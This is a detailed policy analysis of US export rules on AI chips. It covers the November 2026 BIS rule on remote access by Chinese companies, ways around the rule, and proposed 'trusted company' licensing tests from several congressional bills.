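Several companies can share one set of chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba in a YTL data center in Johor. Even if Speedmatrix weren't on the Entity List, it would need a license under the new five-country requirement because its parent is in Singapore. If a Texas startup took its place, that requirement would no longer apply. BIS would have to rely on the rule's separate control on remote access, which covers both American and foreign data centers, and on the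 seller finding out who the real customer was.

### Is headquarters a good enough test?

The best argument for the test is that BIS can apply it immediately, whereas vetting takes people and time. The Data Center VEU program, for instance, required four departments to agree on each applicant. If hyperscalers account for most of the chips going to the five countries, exempting them lets BIS spend its limited staff time on foreign buyers it knows less about. None of the known smuggling cases involves chips from a hyperscaler-run data center, which supports this priority.

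US investigators can also reach an American company more easily than a foreign one. A foreign company that passes an inspection may still be a diversion risk. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case used dummy servers to get past a Commerce Department inspection.

A simple test is also harder to influence through lobbying. An official who has to decide whether a company is "trusted" will hear from that company's lawyers, its home government and perhaps a senator. There is less to argue about when the test is where a company is headquartered, at least once BIS has defined "headquartered".

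These arguments apply well to Microsoft but poorly to the startup in Texas, which has no valuable business to lose. The threat of arrest did not deter Alan Hao Hsu, who also operated from Texas.

The exclusion may make small American companies more useful to smugglers. Before November, a front company in Malaysia could import AI chips without a license, so smugglers had little reason to register one in Delaware. Now a Malaysian front needs a license that an American one doesn't. Forming a company in the United States costs a few hundred dollars and takes days. A smuggler would also need someone to act as the company's American management, but Hao Global and, allegedly, Janford Realtor already had people in the United States. The front could legally ship servers to Johor, and would break the law only when it sent them on from there.

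The monthly reports would at least show BIS that an unknown company had received $150 million of chips. That would help only if someone read the reports and visited the site quickly enough.

The test also gives companies no reason to improve their security, because security doesn't affect whether they are exempt. Under the Diffusion Rule, both the Singaporean telecom company and the Texas startup would have needed guards or alarms and an annual assessment to get the largest allowances. BIS could have kept the exemption for hyperscalers while leaving out unknown firms, for example by requiring a minimum size or a record of past operations. BIS's summary doesn't explain why it didn't.

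### Who wrote the rule, and what remains open

BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work on the rule and written it. This is very unusual for a BIS regulation. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

BIS's reason for advertising this is unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about how long BIS took to act against Megaspeed, so the other departments may have lost patience with the bureau. BIS may also have wanted to distance itself from the result. The licensing officers must now decide what counts as a headquarters under wording that other people chose, which could slow down their answers.

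BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards, so nobody outside the government had a formal chance to point out the gaps beforehand. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it skip the usual notice. BIS had some reason to move quickly, since a long warning would have let buyers in the five countries stock up.

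Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects some of the changes to have major implications for many industries and suggests that companies consider raising concerns in comments, through trade associations or directly with the agency. BIS can revise the rule in response but has set no date for a final version.

Meanwhile, companies in Malaysia have had little guidance. On November 18, the Malaysian government asked the US for clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that officials planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once they officially received the requirements. A day later, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for guidance and support for companies facing the new license requirements. By December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted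 the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times.

No license decision under the five-country requirement had become public by early December. The first ones may go unnoticed, because US law generally keeps license applications confidential and outsiders will mostly have to rely on what applicants announce. An exporter that can't tell whether its customer qualifies for the exclusion can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license anyway. Applying is probably safer for the supplier of the local host in Johor, since a wrong guess about who the end user is could make the whole delivery a violation.

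## Can Chinese companies still rent chips from approved data centers?

Chinese companies can still rent AI chips abroad, but since November 19, 2026, large rentals have required a US license. The threshold is equivalent to 758 of NVIDIA's H100s, or about 200 of its newer GB300s. The rule covers data centers abroad run by either American or foreign cloud companies. It does not appear to cover rentals inside the United States.

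### How a company can use chips it can't buy

A customer in Shanghai can upload data and code to a data center in Malaysia, run the code on the servers there and download the result, which might be a trained AI model. The chips stay in the data center, so counting them would not show who is using them. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed built its business this way, filling data centers across Southeast Asia with NVIDIA chips and selling the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

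A hyperscaler's ability to hold on to its chips doesn't prevent Chinese companies from renting them. The hyperscaler loses money if someone steals a server, but it earns money by renting one to a Chinese customer, which was usually legal until November 2026.

BIS left cloud computing outside the EAR in opinions from 2009 and 2014, and it took a similar view of software. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

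As a result, a seller needed a license to deliver H100s to Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia, but generally not to deliver them to a nearby neocloud that would rent them to Alibaba.

Even so, some past rentals may have been unlawful. The headquarters test covers chips "for" a company based in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrated an earlier version with a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. If a neocloud bought particular machines with a Chinese customer's money, BIS could argue that they were "for" that customer from the start. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

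BIS had already used conditions on chip shipments to control rentals without calling the rentals exports. When it began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, the terms in the Federal Register required the buyer to screen its cloud customers and keep out prohibited users. Exporters also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The November rule applies the same method to data centers around the world.

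### Who has rented chips, and how many?

Both American and foreign clouds have had Chinese customers. Reuters reported in August 2024, after reviewing more than 50 public tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud. Shenzhen University used a Chinese intermediary to buy an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100s and H100s for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). Amazon's list price was then about $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, so that would have rented one for 12 days.

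ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is a much larger customer. The Information reported in 2024 that the company was renting NVIDIA chips from Oracle in the United States. Reporters and analysts have also linked Oracle's data centers in Malaysia to ByteDance, but they haven't confirmed the number of chips.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, had bought 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. Each rack holds 72 chips, or about 2,300 in total. Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, made the servers.

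In June 2025, the same newspaper reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there and wanted to train a model on the data on those drives. It set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent to make the customer's ties to China less obvious.

Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba were larger than any of these. Their agreement was for 2,248 machines, or about 18,000 chips if each machine held eight.

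#### Comparison with smuggling

No public total exists for chips rented to Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS didn't quantify the problem when it announced the rule. The best guide to the scale is still Megaspeed, which had the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at its sites. If most of those served Chinese customers, Megaspeed alone was supplying more than half as many chips as were smuggled in 2024, going by the median estimate.

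Estimates of smuggling have since gone up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. A chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so this would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. That total covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate for 2024 alone. If it is roughly right, smuggling has probably supplied more chips than publicly known rentals have, but unreported rentals could easily change the comparison.

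### What the new section requires

The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule doesn't make renting out a chip an export.

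#### Knowledge

The test applies to what the company knows at the time of the transaction, including what it knows is highly probable. So a server maker can't safely ignore a neocloud's announcement of a deal with ByteDance.

But a seller that does the due diligence the Bureau of Industry and Security requires and finds no Chinese customers can sell without this license, even if the buyer lied. Under the headquarters test, by contrast, a seller can now be liable even if the buyer lied about its parent company. The seller therefore faces less legal risk if a Chinese company secretly rents the chips through the cloud than if it secretly owns the buyer.

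#### The threshold in chips

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP again takes 758 chips, or 95 servers. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. Reaching the threshold therefore takes 200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 60,000), or just under three racks.

It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which makes sense mainly if the limit applies to the total. If it does, ten Chinese startups renting 80 H100s each would put a data center over the limit.

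#### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's computing across several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power at "linked" data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Hyperscalers build their clouds this way, so the rule may be stricter for them than for small companies. If a hyperscaler's ten sites in Asia count as linked, it can rent a total of 757 H100s to Chinese customers before it needs a license, while ten unconnected neoclouds could rent out 757 each.

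#### Changes of use

A data center might buy chips for European customers and sign up a Chinese customer two years later. BIS treats this change of end use as an in-country transfer, so whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, needs a license even if they took no part in the original export.

Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the export controls either. The EAR normally exempt some foreign goods that contain a small share of controlled US parts, but Morrison Foerster says companies can't use this exemption if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

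#### Recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS reasons that these "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models.

This exception could matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both need large recommender systems. Its limits are also hard to enforce, because a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. That customer would then be outside the exception, but the cloud company might have to inspect the customer's workloads closely to detect the change.

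#### Existing services

For data centers that were already renting out more than the limit, the 90 days to obtain a license end on February 17, 2027. BIS has to issue the license by then, so a data center that applies before the deadline could still miss it if BIS is slow.

The penalty for missing it is vague. The data center will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means BIS could stop it from buying more chips. This is a serious threat to a neocloud that plans to keep growing, but less of one to a company that already has all the chips it needs.

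BIS probably chose this wording because it has little power over chips that are already installed and whose use hasn't changed. A data center that keeps serving the same customer isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring anything.

#### How BIS will decide

BIS reviews H200 rentals case by case, as it does shipments of the chip to China that meet its conditions for such sales. The GB300 is too powerful to qualify for that policy, so BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to ship it to China. A Chinese company therefore faces a more lenient standard for renting GB300s in Malaysia than for installing them in Shanghai.

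In its press release, BIS describes the rule's aim as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, wording that allows for differences like this one.

### Does the limit apply to American companies?

US cloud companies need a license to ship chips to their own data centers abroad if they know a Chinese company will use them. BIS's introduction to the rule covers data centers "wherever located" and exempts US-headquartered companies only from the five-country license. For example, a US hyperscaler can ship 5,000 H100s to its own site in Johor without a license, but it needs one if it knows that ByteDance will use a thousand of them. TechSpot mentions possible exceptions for US technology companies without separating the two requirements, which could lead readers to think the exceptions apply to both.

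Data centers in the United States are different because delivering servers from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia isn't an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. BIS's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". ByteDance can therefore apparently keep renting any number of chips from Oracle in Virginia, although other rules, such as those on military end uses, may still apply.

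The table shows how the new section would apply to the earlier rentals, assuming that the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each and that each GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | Multiple of the limit | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon, through an intermediary | One server with eight H100s, for illustration | 0.01 | No |
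| Unnamed Chinese company | Data center in Malaysia | About 2,400 | 3.2 | Yes |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | About 18,000 | 24 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Oracle, in the United States | Not confirmed | Unknown | Apparently not |

If Microsoft, rather than Indosat, had owned the racks in Jakarta, it would still need a license to rent them to INF Tech. It would avoid only the license to bring the chips into Indonesia.

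### Ways around the limit

A cloud company may rent a thousand chips to a reseller in Singapore, which then rents them to a company in Beijing. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so this needs a license if the cloud company knows about it. But the reseller has good reason not to mention its customer, because the cloud company may cancel the contract if it finds out. Shenzhen University's purchase through an intermediary shows that this can happen at a hyperscaler too, although the amount was tiny.

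The Malaysian company in the suitcase story, a nominee for a Chinese company, had local directors and an offshore parent. A data center that traced the ownership to the top should have found the Chinese company, if it had access to the offshore registry. Tracing ownership would not have worked if the nominee had no ownership link to the Chinese company and was simply paid to open the account. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which should include power rented through such a nominee, but only if the provider knows whom the nominee is acting for. A Chinese startup could also leave the rule's coverage by genuinely moving its headquarters to Singapore, if it had no Chinese parent.

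A Chinese company that wants 7,500 H100s could split the order among providers, renting 750 from each of ten unconnected clouds. This would work well for running a finished model or testing many small ones, but poorly for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly and ordinary internet connections are too slow. If the customer joined the ten clusters itself, they might count as linked, but the providers might not know.

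**Staying below the limit.** A company can do a lot with 757 H100s if it has time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, according to its technical report of December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower connections between chips. At 757 chips, the same number of hours would take

2,788,000 ÷ (757 × 24) = 153 days

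So a Chinese company could train a model like V3 in about five months without its provider needing a license. V3 was one of the best Chinese models of its time, but today's strongest models take far more computing power to train, so the limit should make it hard to train one at a single unlicensed site.

Only the cloud company can see most of these evasions, so how well the rule works depends on what the company checks. American hyperscalers have more staff for this than a new neocloud does, but they also have many more customers to check.

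### Is renting better than smuggling?

If Chinese companies are going to get computing power somehow, it may be safer for the United States to let them rent chips through the cloud than to have them smuggle chips in. The United States can't get a smuggled chip back, and its new owner can use it for years. A company that rents has to keep paying, and the cloud provider can see how many chips it is using and close its account within minutes if the US government orders it to.

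The main reply is that closing an account doesn't undo what the customer has already done with it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A customer could download that in about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and keep the model after the account was closed.

If the company lost its account, though, it would still have to find new chips to run the model for its users. The case for renting is therefore much stronger for running models than for training them, but the rule's limit applies to both.

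A provider also has to be willing to cut its customer off. If Megaspeed had closed the account of Alibaba's subsidiary, it might have had to refund billions of dollars in deposits, which could have bankrupted it. A hyperscaler would lose a much smaller part of its business and has far more to fear from the US government, so its size and nationality make it a safer provider in this respect. A data center in the United States would be safer still, which may be the best argument for leaving domestic rentals alone.

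The rule already seems to be affecting the market. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. It adds that Chinese AI companies may move their training to China and keep running models overseas. If so, the work left abroad would be the kind the United States can interrupt most easily.

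But data centers that lose their Chinese tenants may want to sell their chips. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s, chips of the same generation as the GB300, went up for sale after the rule. GPU Mart, a seller, said the rule had caused the surge, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also had Russian and Iranian customers. This is weak evidence, because sellers benefit from making their stock sound like a rare opportunity. Still, a chip that a Chinese company was renting in Malaysia could end up in China because the rental became illegal, and then no one could switch it off.

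The effect on diversion depends on who owns those chips. A hyperscaler can probably find other customers for them. A neocloud that built its data center for one Chinese tenant may have loans to repay and no other tenant, so it would have a motive to sell the chips and less future business to lose if caught.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could let BIS regulate the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control powers to foreign companies' use of controlled items over a network. BIS could then require a license for a rental even if nobody had shipped a chip or changed its use. That would give the agency clearer authority over chips installed before November 2026, and presumably over those in the United States.

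The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports the vote as 369 to 22. The bill had not become law by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. If the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and the House will have to vote again.

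## Who should qualify for easier licensing?

Easier licensing should go to companies that have shown they can keep hold of their chips and know who uses them, wherever they have their headquarters. A headquarters test is much quicker to apply, but it admits small American firms with little to lose and excludes careful foreign ones. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed a stricter American-only standard, the "trusted United States person". The US government has approved two state-backed foreign companies in the Persian Gulf, each for several times the computing power that Microsoft has reported being approved for in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

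### Four possible tests

BIS can apply a **headquarters** test with almost no staff, because the seller does most of the checking. Under this test, companies like Hao Global in Texas qualify and the Singaporean telecom company from the Johor example does not, regardless of their records.

A company fails an **ownership** test if investors in China or another country of concern ultimately hold too many of its shares. The test should catch an American company that a Chinese group has quietly bought. But a Chinese customer can buy chips from a smuggler without owning the smuggler's company. An ownership test would have missed the Chinese money in the Hao Global case if, as seems likely, it was payment for chips.

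Megaspeed raises a similar problem. Its records list large deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary, but these wouldn't have made Alibaba a shareholder. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). An ownership test would catch more cases like this if BIS also counted large deposits and loans from customers.

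Tracing ownership can be slow. A company listed on a US stock exchange knows its biggest shareholders because US law requires most investors to disclose a stake above 5 percent, but a private company may belong to a fund that keeps its own investors secret.

A test of **security and customer checks** comes closest to measuring the risk of diversion. An assessor has to visit the data center, compare the chips with an inventory and read a sample of the customer files. A trading company would fail because it has no data center. Megaspeed had data centers, but any assessor who compared its import records with the chips on site should have refused to approve it.

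This test requires the most work from BIS, and it excludes honest companies that are too small to pay for regular assessments. A company can also deceive inspectors, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with dummy servers.

If eligibility depends on a **promise by the host government**, risky companies in that country qualify along with safe ones, and safe companies whose governments are on poor terms with Washington are excluded. A government that wants more data centers also has reason to promise a lot and investigate little. But the host government's cooperation still matters, because US inspectors need its permission to enter the country and only a government can extradite a suspect.

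| Test | Risky buyers it admits | Safe buyers it excludes | Work for BIS | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Small American front companies | Careful foreign companies | Very little | Register a company in Delaware |
| Ownership | Smugglers whose Chinese customers aren't shareholders | Few, mainly companies with secretive but harmless investors | Moderate | Put the shares in a nominee's name |
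| Security and customer checks | Companies that stage a good inspection | Small companies that can't afford assessments | A lot | Use dummy servers and false customer files |
| Host-government promises | Any bad company in a country with a deal | Good companies in countries without one | Little per company, but slow negotiations | Persuade local officials to look away |

The security test should therefore decide who qualifies. BIS can save effort by checking ownership first, since that will eliminate some applicants before a site visit. Host-government promises mainly help inspectors get access, and are weak evidence of whether a particular company is honest.

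### The "trusted United States person"

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) was mainly about access to scarce chips, and would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another country of concern. It also contained the licensing exemption that Fedasiuk defended for "trusted" US companies. Once BIS had approved a company, the exemption would have covered its own data centers everywhere except in countries under a US arms embargo and a few other places.

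#### What a company would have had to do

The chips had to stay under the company's "ownership and control". That condition is stricter than the US-headquarters exclusion in the November 2026 rule, which may apply if either the ultimate consignee or the end user is American. If a hyperscaler rented servers from a Malaysian neocloud, it wouldn't own them, so the neocloud couldn't use the exemption. A hyperscaler that owned the servers but let a local partner run them might not have met the control requirement.

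However, the condition applied only "once" the chips were "in operation". The wording doesn't clearly cover servers awaiting installation, which are among the easiest to steal.

The company also couldn't put more than half of its computing power outside the United States. A hyperscaler with a million H100s could have kept 500,000 of them abroad, all in Malaysia. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have put only 70,000 in Malaysia.

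This condition would have hindered front companies, although keeping chips in the United States does nothing to protect those abroad from diversion. A Texas startup that wanted 5,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, would have had to install at least as many in the United States, at an additional cost of about $150 million. An honest startup might also have struggled to afford that.

The bill barred "any entity" based in a country of concern from holding more than 10 percent of the company. Read literally, this limited each investor's stake but not their combined stake, so three unrelated Chinese investors could have held 9 percent each, or 27 percent in total.

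The company would have faced an annual "audit or attestation" covering its security, chip locations and ownership. An attestation differs greatly from an audit if it is just a statement signed by the company. Fedasiuk mentioned only audits. He also left out a fifth standard, unrelated to diversion, which was a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

Foreign-owned companies could have met the standard, because the Export Control Reform Act, which the bill would have amended, counts a company organized under US law as a US person whoever owns it. A Delaware subsidiary of a Dutch neocloud could therefore have applied, although BIS might have written stricter rules. The bill gave BIS 90 days to consult the public and write them, which looks optimistic because BIS went more than a year without replacing the Diffusion Rule.

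#### Which license requirement the bill waived

The Senate bill waived the license requirements in sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the EAR. Fedasiuk cites section 742.6 instead of 742.4. His citation matches the House version, which Legisletter's *H.R. 5885* (2026) summarizes.

The difference matters because section 742.4 contains national-security controls, while the main destination-based license requirement for AI chips is in section 742.6, which covers regional stability. Under a literal reading of the Senate bill, trusted companies could still have needed the license it was meant to exempt them from. This was probably a drafting mistake, since a later bill from the same lead sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, cites 742.6.

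Fedasiuk may also have overstated how much the exemption would have helped at the time. He said it would remove friction in places such as Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, Tokyo and Singapore, but in late 2025 American cloud companies needed licenses only for the first two.

#### Who supported the bill, and why it failed

Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the GAIN AI Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Fedasiuk lists Amazon as a supporter too. Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain priority over Chinese buyers and easier exports to their own data centers.

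NVIDIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson complaining that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". None of the major AI developers had taken a formal public position. A supporter of the bill suggested that the developers were afraid NVIDIA would move them to the back of the line for chips.

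The White House also opposed the measure. By September 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the measure would hinder sales of American chips around the world.

Most of the public argument was about the right of first refusal. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), for example, argues that foreign buyers would offer less if they knew an American company could take the deal away at the last minute. The article doesn't discuss the trusted-company exemption. Its criticism ran against the position of two Brookings donors, Amazon and Microsoft.

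The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House's defense bill didn't include it, and negotiators left it out of the final version in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for NVIDIA. The separate House bill had not moved beyond its committee by spring 2026. Hardly anyone had attacked the trusted-company clause, so the defeat is weak evidence of whether Congress would accept that clause in another bill.

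#### The clause in later bills

The trusted-company exemption soon reappeared in two bills. On December 18, 2025, Representative Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which would give Congress oversight of AI chip exports to China and other adversaries. Banks introduced a revised version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on April 30, 2026.

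Also on December 18, a group of House Democrats introduced a competing bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). One of its stated aims was to ease chip transfers to "approved United States persons abroad", so the idea has support in both parties.

| | GAIN AI Act, Senate, 2025 | AI OVERWATCH Act, House, December 2025 | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate, April 2026 |
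|---|---|---|---|
| EAR sections waived | 742.4 and 744.23 | 742.6 and 744.23 | 742.6 and 744.23 |
| Destinations left out of the exemption | Country Groups D:5 and E, Hong Kong, Macau | China, Hong Kong, Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Country Group D:5, Hong Kong, Macau |
| Ownership from countries of concern | 10 percent for any one investor | 10 percent for any one investor | 10 percent combined |
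| Secure repair and disposal of chips | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Know-your-customer checks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Companies from allied countries | Not mentioned | BIS must consider including them | BIS must consider including them |

The April 2026 version is the best of the three for preventing diversion. Its disposal rules would deal with retired chips, which are probably the largest gap in the case for trusting hyperscalers. It closes the 10 percent gap, though a listed company may have trouble proving that it complies, because small shareholders don't have to identify themselves. It also restores restrictions on destinations such as Lebanon, which is under a US arms embargo. The December bill would have opened these destinations to trusted companies.

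Neither version waives section 744.24, which BIS created only in November 2026 to control large rentals to Chinese companies. Unless Congress adds that section to the waiver, a trusted company would still need a license for those rentals.

The December bill would speed up exports to American-owned data centers in allied countries. An ally's own companies would benefit only if BIS chose to extend the exemption to them. Supporters have sometimes described the benefit loosely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation praising "faster exports to trusted allies".

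The bill has come much closer to becoming law than its predecessor did. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Sen. Jim Banks' website, reported that the Senate's defense bill would include it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. The next day, The Business Times reported that the House's final version contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

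Negotiators may have changed or removed the trusted-company clause. The April text set no end date for its ban on selling the most powerful chips to China, but The Business Times describes a ban of at least 18 months, so they have evidently rewritten other parts of the bill.

### Licenses for both kinds of buyer in the Gulf

Both American and local companies need licenses for AI chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so cases there can show how the US government treats a hyperscaler and a foreign buyer when it reviews both.

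Microsoft was the first company to receive approval. Under earlier licenses, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

These figures are in A100 equivalents, not actual chips. By TPP, one GB300 equals about 12 A100s, so the September license would cover about 5,000 GB300s. Comparing the chips by 16-bit speed instead gives about 7,500 GB300s.

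On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, the Emirati national champion, and Humain, a Saudi AI company, both backed by Gulf governments. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A Reuters report carried by KFGO estimated the value of 35,000 such chips at $1 billion.

| Company | Approval | Amount | In A100 equivalents |
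|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Earlier licenses | A mix of A100s, H100s and H200s | 21,500 |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | September 2025 | About 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s | 60,400 |
| G42, UAE | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | About 280,000 to 420,000 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | About 280,000 to 420,000 |

So G42 was allowed to buy three to five times as much computing power as Microsoft's two amounts combined. These amounts are limits on purchases, and G42 may have received much less. Still, the government was evidently willing to approve a very large purchase by a foreign company after negotiating conditions.

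#### Conditions and government promises

Microsoft says it did substantial work to meet the cybersecurity and national-security conditions of its earlier licenses, and that the September approval came with updated and stringent safeguards. Microsoft has an interest in looking careful, but if its account is right, the license requirement improved security even at a hyperscaler, which is a good reason not to exempt hyperscalers unconditionally.

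The Commerce Department said G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute calls this mandate vague and argues that the department should publish the requirements. Other Gulf companies would then know how to qualify.

The UAE and Saudi governments also gave assurances. The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) cites guarantees from UAE officials that American technology would not fall into the wrong hands. According to the US draft rule that Reuters saw in March 2026, Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips.

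The two countries also agreed to invest in the United States. In a statement that Alper and Nellis quote, the Commerce Department presented these deals as a model for wider rules. Investing in an American data center doesn't stop anyone from removing servers in Riyadh. If investment counts toward approval, a rich country with mediocre security could qualify more easily than a poorer one with good security.

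The Gulf licenses also show how hard it can be to separate American buyers from foreign ones. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* notes that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Nine days before the G42 approval, Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that a Microsoft executive predicted the company's own license would lead to others, possibly including one for G42.

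#### Have the companies complied?

The approvals are not evidence that G42 and Humain have kept their promises. When the Commerce Department announced the approvals, BIS was still "engaging" with both companies about the requirements and said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). This suggests that some details were still unsettled.

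BIS should be able to learn a lot from these licenses if it collects similar reports from every license holder. Microsoft and G42 operate in the same country under the same regulator, so BIS could compare how many chips each has lost, how quickly each noticed and how well each knows its customers. That comparison would be better evidence than the public smuggling cases, though two companies are too few for a general conclusion.

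### A status that any company could earn

BIS could publish one set of conditions and give lighter treatment to any company that met them. The company would then be able to import AI chips up to a set limit by notifying BIS, and would need an ordinary license for anything more. To qualify, it would have to:

- own and control the chips from delivery until BIS approved their sale or received proof of their destruction
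- show that investors from countries of concern held no more than 10 percent of it in total, and disclose any large loans or deposits from customers
- pass a yearly assessment of its security, chip inventory and customer files by an assessor that BIS had chosen
- identify the ultimate parent of every customer renting more than 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s

BIS should choose the assessor because a company that hires its own can look for a lenient one. The limit of 63 H100s is far below the 758 at which rentals to Chinese companies need a license, so a customer would have to split its order among many accounts to escape notice.

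#### How many chips?

BIS could base the limit on the same comparison of gain and risk that separates hyperscalers from shell companies. If smuggled chips sell for double the manufacturer's price, a company that cares only about money should keep its chips as long as they cost less than

limit = p × (C + L)

where p and L are again the chance of being caught and the lost future profit, and C is the money that the US government could actually collect.

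The table applies this to some of the buyers from the Johor example, at $30,000 per H100. The financial figures are invented. The chance of being caught is again Epoch AI's 25 percent, rising to an assumed 50 percent with surprise inspections.

| Company | Collectable money (C) | Future profit (L) | Chance of being caught (p) | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Texas startup | $1 million | None | 25% | $0.25 million | 8 |
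| Singaporean telecom company | None | $300 million | 25% | $75 million | 2,500 |
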